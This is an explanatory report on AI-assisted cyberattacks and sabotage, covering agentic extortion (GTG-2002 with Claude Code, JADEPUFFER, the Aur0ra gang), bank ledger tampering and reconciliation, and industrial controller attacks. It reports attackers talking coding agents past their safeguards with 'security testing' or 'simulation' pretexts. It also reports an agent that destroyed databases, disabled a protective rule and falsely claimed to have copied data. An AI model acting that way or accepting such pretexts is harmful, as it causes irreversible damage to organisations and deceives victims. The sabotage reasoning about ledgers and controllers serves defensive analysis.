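An attacker had already used an AI agent for extortion when the Replit accident made the news. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report says that the attacker, which the company calls GTG-2002, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that the attacker gave the agent a file of standing instructions. The file claimed that the work was security testing under official support contracts, and explained how to attack and which targets to prioritise.

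Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and helped the attacker move through the networks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025), the attacker let Claude decide which data to copy. Claude then used the victims' financial records to estimate what they could pay, suggested ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes. The actual demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

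The attacker encrypted nothing and left the victims with their databases, but threatened to publish the stolen records. This kind of extortion is simpler for the attacker because there are no encryption keys to manage. The case shows an agent finding and reading valuable records in real organisations, but not damaging them. Nearly all of the information about the case comes from Anthropic, and the victims remain anonymous.

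In the same report, Anthropic described a seller based in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold versions of it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. In this case, no AI agent carried out the attacks.

### PromptLock, a prototype

At about the same time, the security company ESET found samples of ransomware it named PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. PromptLock contains prompts that it sends to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. The model then writes the attack scripts on the spot for Windows, Linux or Mac computers, whereas ordinary ransomware comes with its instructions already written. PromptLock examines the files on a machine and copies or encrypts them depending on their content. Its function for destroying files was inactive.

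ESET regarded PromptLock as a proof of concept, not an active threat, and did not report a victim. PromptLock shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliably the model would choose the right files in a real company. The choice of model also matters for defence. Anthropic could ban GTG-2002 because the attacker was using its service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their own copies.

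### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, has made the strongest claim that an agent carried out a destructive attack on a database. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

The agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys and examined the machines around it. The real target was a separate production server, also open to the internet, which held a database and a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in there with the database's most powerful administrator account. Sysdig did not see the agent find that password and doesn't know where it came from.

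With full permission, the agent first added a false record to the database to make itself an administrator of the settings service. When the new account failed to log in, the agent diagnosed the fault and corrected it 31 seconds later. This small, unauthorized change to the database might have stayed hidden if the agent had stopped there.

The agent then encrypted all 1,342 stored settings with the database's own encryption function, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in a new table. It generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so payment could not have brought the settings back. It then began deleting whole databases. One deletion failed because a rule protected the links between records. An administrator's account can also switch off such rules, so the agent did this, deleted the database and switched the rule on again.

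The agent wrote a comment in its code that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. A victim who believed the comment might have paid for data that no longer existed.

Clark's evidence that a language model was involved is fairly strong. The commands came with explanations of why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in throwaway code. More than 600 commands came in a short time, and the corrections addressed the specific errors. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working wallet that has received many payments, and Clark leaves open whether the operator controlled it.

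The evidence about the damage is weaker. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from material it captured on the first server. Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* notes that Sysdig has not named the victim, so outsiders can't ask the owner what happened to the database. Clark mentions "planted" text that the agent read and acted on, which suggests that the first server may have been a decoy. That would explain how Sysdig recorded so much, though the second server need not have been a decoy too.

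Other security companies objected mainly to the word "autonomous". In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of Expel, a security monitoring company, argues that a human operator was directing the model. He adds that the operator looked like an amateur, since nobody had made sure the key was kept. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Hindustan Times that there was no evidence the agent had chosen the victim or started the attack.

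Their point doesn't contradict Sysdig's evidence about how the attack proceeded after it began. If the operator was unskilled but had a capable agent, that is, if anything, more worrying for database owners, because such a person can destroy a database without being competent enough to restore it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports Sysdig's July 2026 findings that the same operator returned to the first server with purpose-built ransomware. The new program targets about 180 file types, many of which are used to store trained AI models. Sysdig saw the operator put it in place, but this does not show that it destroyed any models.

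### Ransomware gangs that use agents

The evidence is better for a gang called Aur0ra, although its agents did less of the work. The gang accidentally left a server open to the internet, where Gambit Security, the start-up that uncovered the Mexican campaign, found records of 28 chat sessions with a Cursor agent. In *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*, carried by Business Standard, Reuters reports that it read parts of the logs itself and identified six victims. They included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a title insurance company in Louisiana.

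The logs run from 8 April to 21 May 2026. The hackers told the agent that the work was a simulation and asked it for administrator accounts and working passwords. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins or whether each one led to theft and extortion. Eyal Sela of Gambit estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster, but this is an expert's guess.

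Sophos, another security vendor, recovered further material in late August. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the attackers gave agents login details, targets and objectives. The agents then mapped the networks, looked for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and moved between machines with little further input. In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages every user's account, and Aur0ra later listed three of those victims on its website for stolen data. The attackers told one agent to find the victim's backup and storage servers. People still carried out the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

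In September 2026, an attacker using ransomware from the 3AM group encrypted 37 machines belonging to a group of British schools. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* summarises an investigation by the security vendor Bitdefender. In the first recorded activity, the attacker stole login details from the schools' backup systems on 10 September. The attacker copied about 40 financial files and began extending access to other schools on 19 September.

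Bitdefender had no chat logs, so it inferred the use of AI from timing. AI's role is therefore much less certain than the encryption of the machines. When a command failed, the next attempt usually followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. New tasks took minutes to begin. Bitdefender concluded that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu calls this the first case of its kind that the company has investigated. The inference is reasonable, but a person with prepared scripts could produce some of the same pattern, and timing is weaker evidence than Aur0ra's own conversations.

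Criminals' own claims deserve more suspicion, because extortionists benefit from looking unstoppable. In November 2026, a new group called n0n claimed to have stolen data from two large credit card companies and a bank. National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* credits the group with 365 victims in three months and describes its agents as independent. The bank denied any attack and blamed its outage on a software bug, and one of the card companies said that the attackers had not compromised payment card data. The group did publish some stolen data, but that does not show that agents carried out the thefts.

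Estimates of how often attackers use AI vary widely with the method. Semperis, a security vendor, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, and CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that 84% of the ransomware victims said attackers had used AI. Sophos staff marked 86 of its customers' cases from the year to late June 2026 as involving AI, and the company reviewed each one and confirmed hostile use in 34. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covers only ransomware and the casework covers all kinds of attack. Still, more than half of the cases Sophos staff had marked failed a closer check, and most victims who answer a survey have no chat logs or command timings to check against.

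## Sabotage of financial records

A false number in an ordinary database table goes undetected as long as it looks plausible, but one in a bank's ledger also has to agree with other numbers, some in the same ledger and some in records that other organisations keep. Bookkeepers developed these comparisons centuries ago to catch mistakes and dishonest clerks. The comparisons work the same way against false entries made by an intruder or an AI agent, but they do not prevent either from deleting records.

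### How a false entry comes to light

Banks use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in at least two accounts. When a customer deposits £50 in cash, the bank adds £50 to its cash and £50 to what it owes the customer. If staff do this consistently, the bank's assets equal what it owes plus its owners' stake. An accountant can check that the two totals match without knowing anything about the individual transactions.

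The other party to a transaction also has its own entry for it. Payment systems list the payments they have carried out, and custodians, the firms that hold shares and bonds for investors, list who owns them. Banks reconcile their books with these lists, often daily, and keep audit logs that show which user made each change and when. Accountants normally correct a mistake by adding a new entry that cancels the old one, so an overwritten figure is suspicious in itself.

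Suppose Bank A has 1,000 on deposit at Bank B and has lent 4,000 to its customers, so its assets are 5,000. It owes depositors 4,500 and the remaining 500 belongs to its owners, so its liabilities and equity also total 5,000. An intruder then changes Bank A's record of its deposit at Bank B from 1,000 to 700. Its recorded assets fall to 4,700, while its liabilities and equity stay at 5,000. The difference of 300 shows that the books contain an error, but not which account is wrong.

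An intruder who knows some bookkeeping could also take 300 off the other side, say by cutting what Bank A owes one depositor from 800 to 500. Bank A's books would then balance again, at 4,700. But Bank B's statement that evening would still show 1,000, because Bank B keeps its records on its own computers, which the intruder never reached. Bank A's staff would find a difference of 300 that no payment in Bank B's list explains. The depositor would probably complain about the missing 300 too.

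To get past this comparison, the intruder would have to break into Bank B and lower its record of what it owes Bank A. Bank B's books would then be out by 300 and need a second false entry, which might contradict the records of another customer or bank. An AI agent might be good at the tedious work of keeping many false entries consistent, but it would still need access to every organisation that holds a copy of the affected records.

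A serious gap in reconciliation is that it does not detect an unauthorised payment that both banks record. If the intruder uses stolen credentials to order a payment of 300 from Bank A's deposit to a stranger, Bank B carries out the order and both banks record it. Their records agree even though the money is gone, so somebody still has to recognise that nobody at Bank A wanted the payment. Reconciliation also cannot check figures that have no outside copy. A bank's estimate of how much of a loan it will get back, for example, may exist only in its own files.

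### When thousands of records disagree

Finding a difference is quicker than working out which figure is right. Bank A's staff can probably settle a single difference of 300 with a phone call to Bank B. If 40,000 accounts disagree and each takes 20 minutes to investigate, the work would take about 13,300 hours, or nearly 17 working days for a team of 100. Software could resolve the simple cases much faster, but after a break-in the bank would first have to check that nobody had tampered with it.

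In the meantime, the bank has to decide whether to keep making payments. If a customer's recorded balance is 900 and the true one is 200, a withdrawal of 900 costs the bank 700 that it may never recover. If the recorded balance is too low, the bank refuses people their own money. Stopping all payments keeps the bank from acting on wrong balances, but then employers cannot pay wages and shops cannot pay suppliers.

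Sabotage at one bank can also affect others. If Bank A's records have been altered, it may not know how much cash it has, so it can't reliably promise to make a payment that afternoon, and Bank B may hesitate to send it money. An intruder who alters 2% of the records could therefore halt business that depends on the other 98%, because at first nobody knows which records are false. A loss of integrity then becomes a loss of availability, even if the intruder is discovered and the false entries don't balance.

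### Three attacks on banks

Attackers have damaged bank records before, though by cruder methods and for different reasons. The Korea Times (2011) reports prosecutors' findings that attackers destroyed 273 of the 587 servers at Nonghyup, South Korea's agricultural banking cooperative, on 12 April 2011. The attackers launched a destructive program over the internet at 4:50 p.m. and followed it with two more waves. About half an hour after the first attack, they erased the evidence from the laptop they had used to issue the commands. The laptop belonged to an employee of IBM, an outside contractor. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Is NKorea behind cyber attack on SKorean bank?*, prosecutors believed the attackers had controlled it since the previous September.

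The damage was obvious because the bank stopped working. Nonghyup said it had lost some transaction histories as well as servers. It restored part of its service after three days, but International Business Times' *North Korea hackers behind attack on S.Korea bank* reports that millions of customers could not use its credit cards and cash machines for more than a week. UPI's *South Korea blames North for cyberattack* (2011) says the whole network was paralyzed for a week. The figures probably differ because services returned at different times.

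Prosecutors blamed North Korea after analysing 81 pieces of malicious code. Tech Wire Asia's *NKorea denies hacking into SKorean bank’s network* (2011) reports that North Korea called the charge a fabrication. Many South Korean IT experts also rejected the prosecutors' account. Prosecutors also said that the crash might not have happened if Nonghyup had managed its systems under strict rules, a finding that seems less open to dispute.

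The Bangladesh Bank case is closer to falsification. In February 2016, thieves sent forged payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank had an account. They sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. CIO's *Bangladesh Bank attackers used custom malware that hijacked SWIFT software* reports that the thieves tried to transfer $951 million. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. According to SecurityWeek, security systems and typing errors in some of the orders prevented the full theft.

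The thieves then had to stop the bank from noticing. Researchers at BAE Systems, a British defence and security company, analysed malware that somebody in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public collection. According to Fortune (2016), they found that it could delete the bank's records of outgoing transfers, intercept incoming messages that confirmed them and alter the balances in the logs. The malware also tampered with the paper copies that a printer at the bank produced of each transfer request.

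The thieves could not change the New York Fed's records, so they in effect attacked reconciliation, by interfering with the information that staff in Dhaka would have compared with their own books. Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform* quotes a SWIFT statement that the malware hid traces only in the customer's local database and did not affect the central network. SWIFT had an interest in saying so, because Bangladeshi police held it partly to blame, but nothing in BAE's findings contradicts it. The thieves needed only a local cover-up until they had moved the money.

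During the cover-up, the bank took nearly four days to halt the payments, according to SecurityWeek. The bank attributed the delay to printer and software problems. The $81 million was still missing when BAE published its analysis in late April. SWIFT responded with a software update that it said would help customers "spot inconsistencies in their local database records", Security Affairs reports.

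A cyberattack hit Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah on 17 June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. The Algemeiner's *Suspected Israeli Hackers Claim to Destroy Data at Iran’s Bank Sepah* reports that Predatory Sparrow, a group with suspected ties to Israel, claimed to have destroyed the bank's data because the bank helped fund Iran's military. Customers had trouble reaching their accounts, withdrawing money and paying by card. The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation* adds that the disruption may have affected petrol stations, which relied on the bank to process payments.

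This Is Beirut's *Cyberattack Hits State-Owned Bank in Iran* reports that Iran's Fars news agency expected a repair within hours. Two days later, Iranian officials said they had restored one of the two affected banks, Sepah and Pasargad, and were still working on the other, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2025).

Hamidreza Amouzegar, an employee of Dotin, which provides software to Iranian banks, later wrote on LinkedIn that Sepah's main data centre had stopped working and that all the stored data appeared to be corrupted. He said engineers tried to switch to the recovery site and found the same damage there. Iran International, an opposition news outlet, reports his account and says that the two banks' online services and cash machines remained largely unavailable until about mid-July, roughly a month after the attack.

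Amouzegar's account supports much of what Predatory Sparrow claimed, and Amouzegar's employer gained nothing by confirming it. The account doesn't prove that the attackers permanently destroyed the ledger. The services eventually returned, which suggests that usable records survived or that the banks could rebuild them.

The destruction at Nonghyup and Sepah was obvious within hours and took a week to a month to repair. The false records at Bangladesh Bank did less damage to the systems, but they delayed the response while the attackers moved the money on. Apparently, none of the attackers tried to leave a bank running for months on false balances. Double entry and reconciliation are best at exposing that kind of sabotage.

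### AI and bank ledgers

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker used AI to sabotage a financial ledger by altering or destroying it. The Nonghyup and Bangladesh attacks predate today's AI agents, and the reports on Bank Sepah do not mention AI.

The closest recent case is an intrusion into South Korean banks. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry it out. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, includes CrowdStrike's statement but mentions no altered or destroyed records. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, did not say with certainty how the attacker used AI.

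The JADEPUFFER attack shows more of the ability needed to sabotage financial records, since Sysdig reported that the agent both altered and destroyed records. However, the records Sysdig described were stored program settings, and no counterparty holds a second copy of those. An agent with the right permissions would find it no harder technically to change a bank's ledger, but the change would be harder to hide because counterparties keep their own records.

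The lack of a confirmed case is somewhat more reassuring here than it was for water bills, because banks compare their records so often that a large false balance should be discovered within days. It still isn't conclusive, because banks have reasons to keep quiet about an intrusion, and investigators can't always tell from a damaged database whether an AI agent issued the commands.

### Whether distrust could spread

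A year after the Bangladesh theft, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that governments should treat false financial data as a danger in its own right. Their paper, *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, proposed that states explicitly promise not to use offensive cyber tools that could undermine financial stability. Under the version in a related policy brief for the G20 group of large economies, on the Global Solutions Initiative website, governments would refrain from corrupting financial data in peace and in war, and would cooperate when such an attack occurred.

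Maurer and colleagues consider the manipulation of data a greater risk to the whole system than other forms of financial coercion. They start from the financial crisis that began in 2007, which showed how much finance depends on trust and how quickly trust can fail. Banks in that crisis had real losses on bad loans, but falsified data could cause distrust even when every bank is sound, because a bank that can't establish its own balances can't prove that it is solvent. If other banks then hold back payments to it, its customers and creditors may run short of money and fail to pay others.

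R Street Institute's *Toward a global norm against manipulating integrity of financial data* compares such manipulation with an attack on an electrical grid, which would mostly affect one country and its neighbours. Financial effects are not confined to a region, so a bankruptcy in one country can cause losses in another. The G20 brief adds that the risk will grow as countries give up cash. This seems right, because people with cash can still buy food while their bank checks its records.

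A counterargument is that redundancy and delay would limit the harm. Several organisations record each transaction, so its details would disappear only if all of them lost or corrupted their copies. Many markets also leave time between a trade and the exchange of money and securities, commonly one or two working days for shares, so both sides can compare records and correct a false trade before settling it. In an emergency, central banks can lend to a sound bank that is temporarily short of cash, and authorities can close a market while firms check their books.

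Past attacks mostly support this reply. The Bangladesh theft largely failed because other parties blocked transfers before completion, and neither it nor the Nonghyup attack set off a banking crisis. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, says that most cyber incidents in finance have affected individual institutions without impairing the wider system. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that attacks have rarely succeeded, seldom overlapped and been expensive to coordinate. But these conditions may change, and the ESRB expects AI to make attacks cheaper and easier to combine.

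So the dispute depends heavily on whether the copies are independent. Banks A and B keep separate records, but if both use the same accounting software, one flaw could let an intruder into both. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), economists and cyber specialists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argue that the main danger comes from the speed and breadth with which AI can find and exploit flaws in technology that many institutions share, more than from any new kind of attack. They also mention limits, such as AI being less effective against systems built for one institution. The paper gives its authors' views, not an official IMF position.

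Delay offers less protection for payments that settle immediately. Instant payment systems move money in seconds, and the largest transfers between banks often become final individually during the day, so correcting a payment may require the recipient's cooperation. A central payment system also has few substitutes. Adrian and colleagues cite failures of the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 and the European TARGET system in February 2025, when technical problems affected core markets without any attack.

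Distrust could also spread while the records are correct. In one of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, attackers disrupt payment and settlement systems while a disinformation campaign frightens the public. In another, customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones after a series of thefts and ransomware attacks, because they fear their own bank will be next. The ESRB attaches no probability to either scenario, and neither is mainly about falsified ledgers. They illustrate how depositors react to what they believe about their bank, and reconciliation can't reassure them until it is finished.

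The reply seems strong for false entries at a single bank, but much weaker for simultaneous attacks on many banks or for an attack on an institution they all use to settle payments.

The proposed norm would address only some of these attacks. As an agreement between governments, it would not bind thieves or extortionists, and the dispute over who attacked Nonghyup shows how hard it can be to prove that a government violated it. The Bank Sepah attack, which took place during a war and has a suspected link to a state, comes close to what the G20 brief proposed that governments rule out.

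### What financial authorities did in 2026

For much of 2026, financial authorities warned about frontier AI models, the most capable models available, and asked banks to prepare for successful attacks. In a joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that these models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. The European Systemic Risk Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the Malta Financial Services Authority's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026).

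The ESRB's main concern is that AI could leave banks only hours, instead of the usual weeks, to test and install software makers' repairs for security flaws before attackers can exploit those flaws widely. It says this is partly because a model can study a published repair to work out what was wrong. Banks can't safely install every repair immediately, since a faulty one can stop a payment system just as an attack can. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities for the G20, gave the same warning in June, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026).

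FSB chair Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, raised the matter with G20 finance ministers in a letter at the end of August. He called for governments to support the safe release of powerful models, and for financial firms to ensure that they and their most important suppliers can respond to and recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call for firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The FSB can recommend such measures, but national authorities have to impose them.

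The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) similarly urges banks to use AI to detect fraud and find flaws, and says that supervisors increasingly need to check whether people oversee those tools properly. Adrian and colleagues put more emphasis on using strict access controls and barriers inside the network to limit the damage after a break-in. In October the IMF warned that an attack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence.

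American regulators have focused on the agents that banks run themselves. According to Reuters' unnamed sources in the Khaleej Times report, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have been asking banks what limits they place on agents used for cybersecurity, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The three regulators declined to comment. These questions are relevant to accidents like the one that destroyed PocketOS's database, since an agent with permission to change a ledger could do a great deal of damage before the evening's reconciliation.

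The same sources say that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. ECB president Christine Lagarde, who also chairs the ESRB, warned in a speech in Frankfurt that European banks depend on American companies for the most capable models, including those they might use for defence. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, she said that a US export-control directive in June had led one provider to cut off access abruptly. The company restored access to one of the two affected models weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations the US government had vetted.

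The Bank of England has been the most specific about recovery. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said on 15 October that banks can no longer assume they will keep attackers out. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, in which entirely separate systems can take over a bank's core services if its main systems fail. Breeden wants the authorities and banks to plan this across the whole financial system, because a bank with working computers still can't settle payments with institutions whose systems are down.

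Most of these measures are warnings, questions and supervisory pressure, with no new binding rules for frontier models. The EU already had the broadest legal requirements. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology failures of any cause. Separate recovery systems would have helped Bank Sepah, where the damage also reached the recovery site, but only if the bank had protected copies of its records to load onto them.

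## From access to a controller to physical damage

An intruder who can send commands to a programmable logic controller (PLC) can change the values in its memory or replace its program. Most random changes would do no lasting harm. Engineers design plants to tolerate drifting sensors, stuck valves and mistyped numbers, and this also protects against a good deal of sabotage. To break something, the intruder has to know which change would cause damage and what else in the plant would undo it. Attackers in past incidents at industrial plants differed widely in how much of this process knowledge they had.

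### What happens to a changed value

A PLC might keep the water in a tower at about 4 metres by switching a pump on and off, repeating its control loop perhaps ten times a second (all figures for this tower are invented). Its memory holds the level reading, the target and the pump command, along with many less important numbers, such as the hours the pump has run.

If an intruder changes the running hours, the only effect is that a maintenance crew may service the pump at the wrong time. If the intruder overwrites the pump command, the change lasts a tenth of a second at most, until the PLC recalculates the command. A false level reading disappears just as fast, because the next real reading replaces it.

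Feedback corrects some longer-lasting changes. If the intruder partly closes a valve so that the tower fills at half the usual rate, the PLC runs the pump for longer, until the level reaches the target.

The target is more useful to an intruder, because the PLC doesn't recalculate it. If the intruder raises it from 4 metres to 7, the control loop drives the water towards a level the tower can't hold. The new target stays in place unless an operator or the supervisory software sends the old one again. Replacing the program also has a lasting effect, because the new program produces the wrong command in every cycle.

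Even then, the damage takes time. If the tower has a floor area of 100 square metres and gains 50 cubic metres of water an hour, the level rises half a metre an hour. It would take four hours to rise from 4 metres to the overflow level of 6 metres, and an operator may notice before then. A float switch at 5.8 metres, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would stop the pump after a little over three and a half hours, whatever command the PLC sent. If the switch failed as well, the town would probably lose some water through an overflow pipe.

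When the pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota, staff had plenty of time to respond. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and that the water tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days. Operators can have only seconds to respond to a problem with a turbine or compressor, so the owners of these machines rely more on automatic protection than on an operator's attention.

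### Safety systems and false displays

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves or switches that takes no part in normal control. When a measurement passes a fixed limit, the system moves the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down.

Suppose a PLC holds a boiler at 8 bar, and a safety instrumented system with its own pressure sensor cuts off the fuel at 10 bar. An intruder who raises the PLC's target to 12 bar causes a shutdown at 10, which loses the plant some production but leaves the boiler intact. To burst the boiler, the intruder would also have to disable the safety system without triggering a shutdown. Many boilers also have a spring-loaded relief valve, which an intruder can't reach over a network because it contains no computer.

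This protection depends on the safety system being separate. Small plants often keep their alarms and shutdown rules in the PLC that runs the pumps, so an intruder who can rewrite its program can also remove the protection. Seven US agencies described such an attempt in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory they issued in April and updated on 22 July. At one US site, the intruders loaded a program that kept the ordinary control functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies reported no damaged equipment in that case.

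If automatic protection fails, the last defence is an operator who can stop the pump by hand, but the operator will not know to do so if a false display hides the rising water. If the display shows the tower nearly empty, a conscientious operator may even cause the damage by starting a second pump.

To keep deceiving the operator, an intruder has to know what normal operation looks like. A level that stays at exactly 4.00 metres all day would look odd to anyone who knows the tower. The intruder also has to falsify every reading the operator might compare, though a gauge on the tower would still show the real level.

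### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

The best-known industrial sabotage relied on detailed knowledge of the process it targeted. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Outside estimates suggest it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its developers, widely believed to be American and Israeli, had studied the plant's equipment closely enough to design the malware to do nothing to controllers with a different arrangement.

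The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 needed to know less about how machines fail. They took over the operators' controls at regional power companies and opened circuit breakers. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* puts the number of people affected at 250,000. Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos later concluded that the second group had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have caused physical damage when crews restored the power, but had failed because of mistakes in the attack.

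In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety instrumented system and put malware now known as Triton on its controllers, apparently so they could disable or misuse the protection. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the subsequent investigation uncovered the malware. The plant lost production, but there was no explosion. Attackers can therefore reach a safety system, but it is hard to tamper with because its controllers shut the plant down when they detect a fault.

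All of these attackers probably had state support and months or years to prepare. Only the Stuxnet attackers are known to have destroyed a large amount of equipment.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, cyberattacks hit several Polish energy sites and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyberattack response teams, called the operation purely destructive and compared it to arson.

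According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers disabled equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms, so grid operators could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all these farms had stopped generating.

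Part of this work appears to have been automated. Within each site, the attackers damaged devices in the order of their network addresses, regardless of what each device did. They seem to have wanted to break whatever they could reach, which takes little understanding of how a wind farm works. At a combined heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a wiper before it could destroy the company's data.

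The attackers got furthest at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how the attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the grid operator ran for its equipment. They entered the plant's network on 18 December and explored it for a week. On the morning of 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked staff out of them. A steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use shut down.

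The attackers were still in the network when staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The repair also erased the controllers' logs. The attackers then damaged the device they had come in through, so investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the route.

The attackers had access to the plant's systems for a week but caused only a short outage. Stopping a controller is about the simplest thing an intruder can do to it, and a steam turbine has to be able to shut down safely in any case. The attackers also tried to reach some of the drives that set the speed of motors but failed, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. They connected to two other drives, but investigators could not tell what they did there, if anything.

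The plant's owner at first blamed an engineering contractor because maintenance was under way that day. The owner reported the stoppage only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. Without those attacks, the plant might have recorded the stoppage as a contractor's mistake, so published counts of industrial attacks probably miss some.

CERT Polska found strong evidence that some of the attackers' actions at the second plant were automated, but it doesn't mention AI in its analysis, and an ordinary script could have performed them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence.

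### A destroyed refrigeration plant and malware that failed

On 3 August, Kaspersky, a Russian company that sells security software to industrial firms, published *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review that covers two very different attempts at sabotage aimed at Israel.

In the first case, an attacker destroyed the compressors in a food company's refrigeration system and released the refrigerant into the air. The attacker also locked the operators out of the central controller. Engineers could not get identical compressors, so they rebuilt much of the system around different ones, which took most of a week. In a related case, the attacker changed operating limits and alarm thresholds together, and the company would have lost products if its employees hadn't noticed. Profero, the security company that investigated, attributes the attacks to Cyber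 Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front for the Iranian state.

The attacker had to know which combination of conditions would destroy a refrigeration compressor, and how to keep the usual protections from preventing those conditions. Kaspersky's researchers were surprised by how well the attacker understood such systems.

The second attempt was ZionSiphon, malware intended for water treatment and desalination plants. It first checks whether it is on a computer in Israel, but an error in the check makes it delete itself. Darktrace, the security company that analysed it, believes an activated version could do serious damage by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. That seems doubtful for the version Darktrace found, because the function for raising chlorine only adds text to a settings file and most of the code for communicating with controllers is unfinished.

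Process knowledge explains much of the difference between these two outcomes, though Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that it explains all of it. ZionSiphon also failed because of an ordinary programming error in its country check, and AI tools are already good at finding such errors. An attacker could fix the check with an AI tool's help and still have malware that does little to a real plant.

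Kaspersky's review reports AI-generated code in several other campaigns but not in these two. So the most destructive industrial attack in the review has no reported connection to AI.

The review also covers fast16, sabotage malware that researchers at the security company SentinelOne recently uncovered. It dates from 2005, about five years before Stuxnet was discovered. Without touching a controller, fast16 changed the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, by amounts small enough that the results still looked ordinary. Its developers must have known both the software and the physics well.

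### Controller attacks in 2026 with no public link to AI

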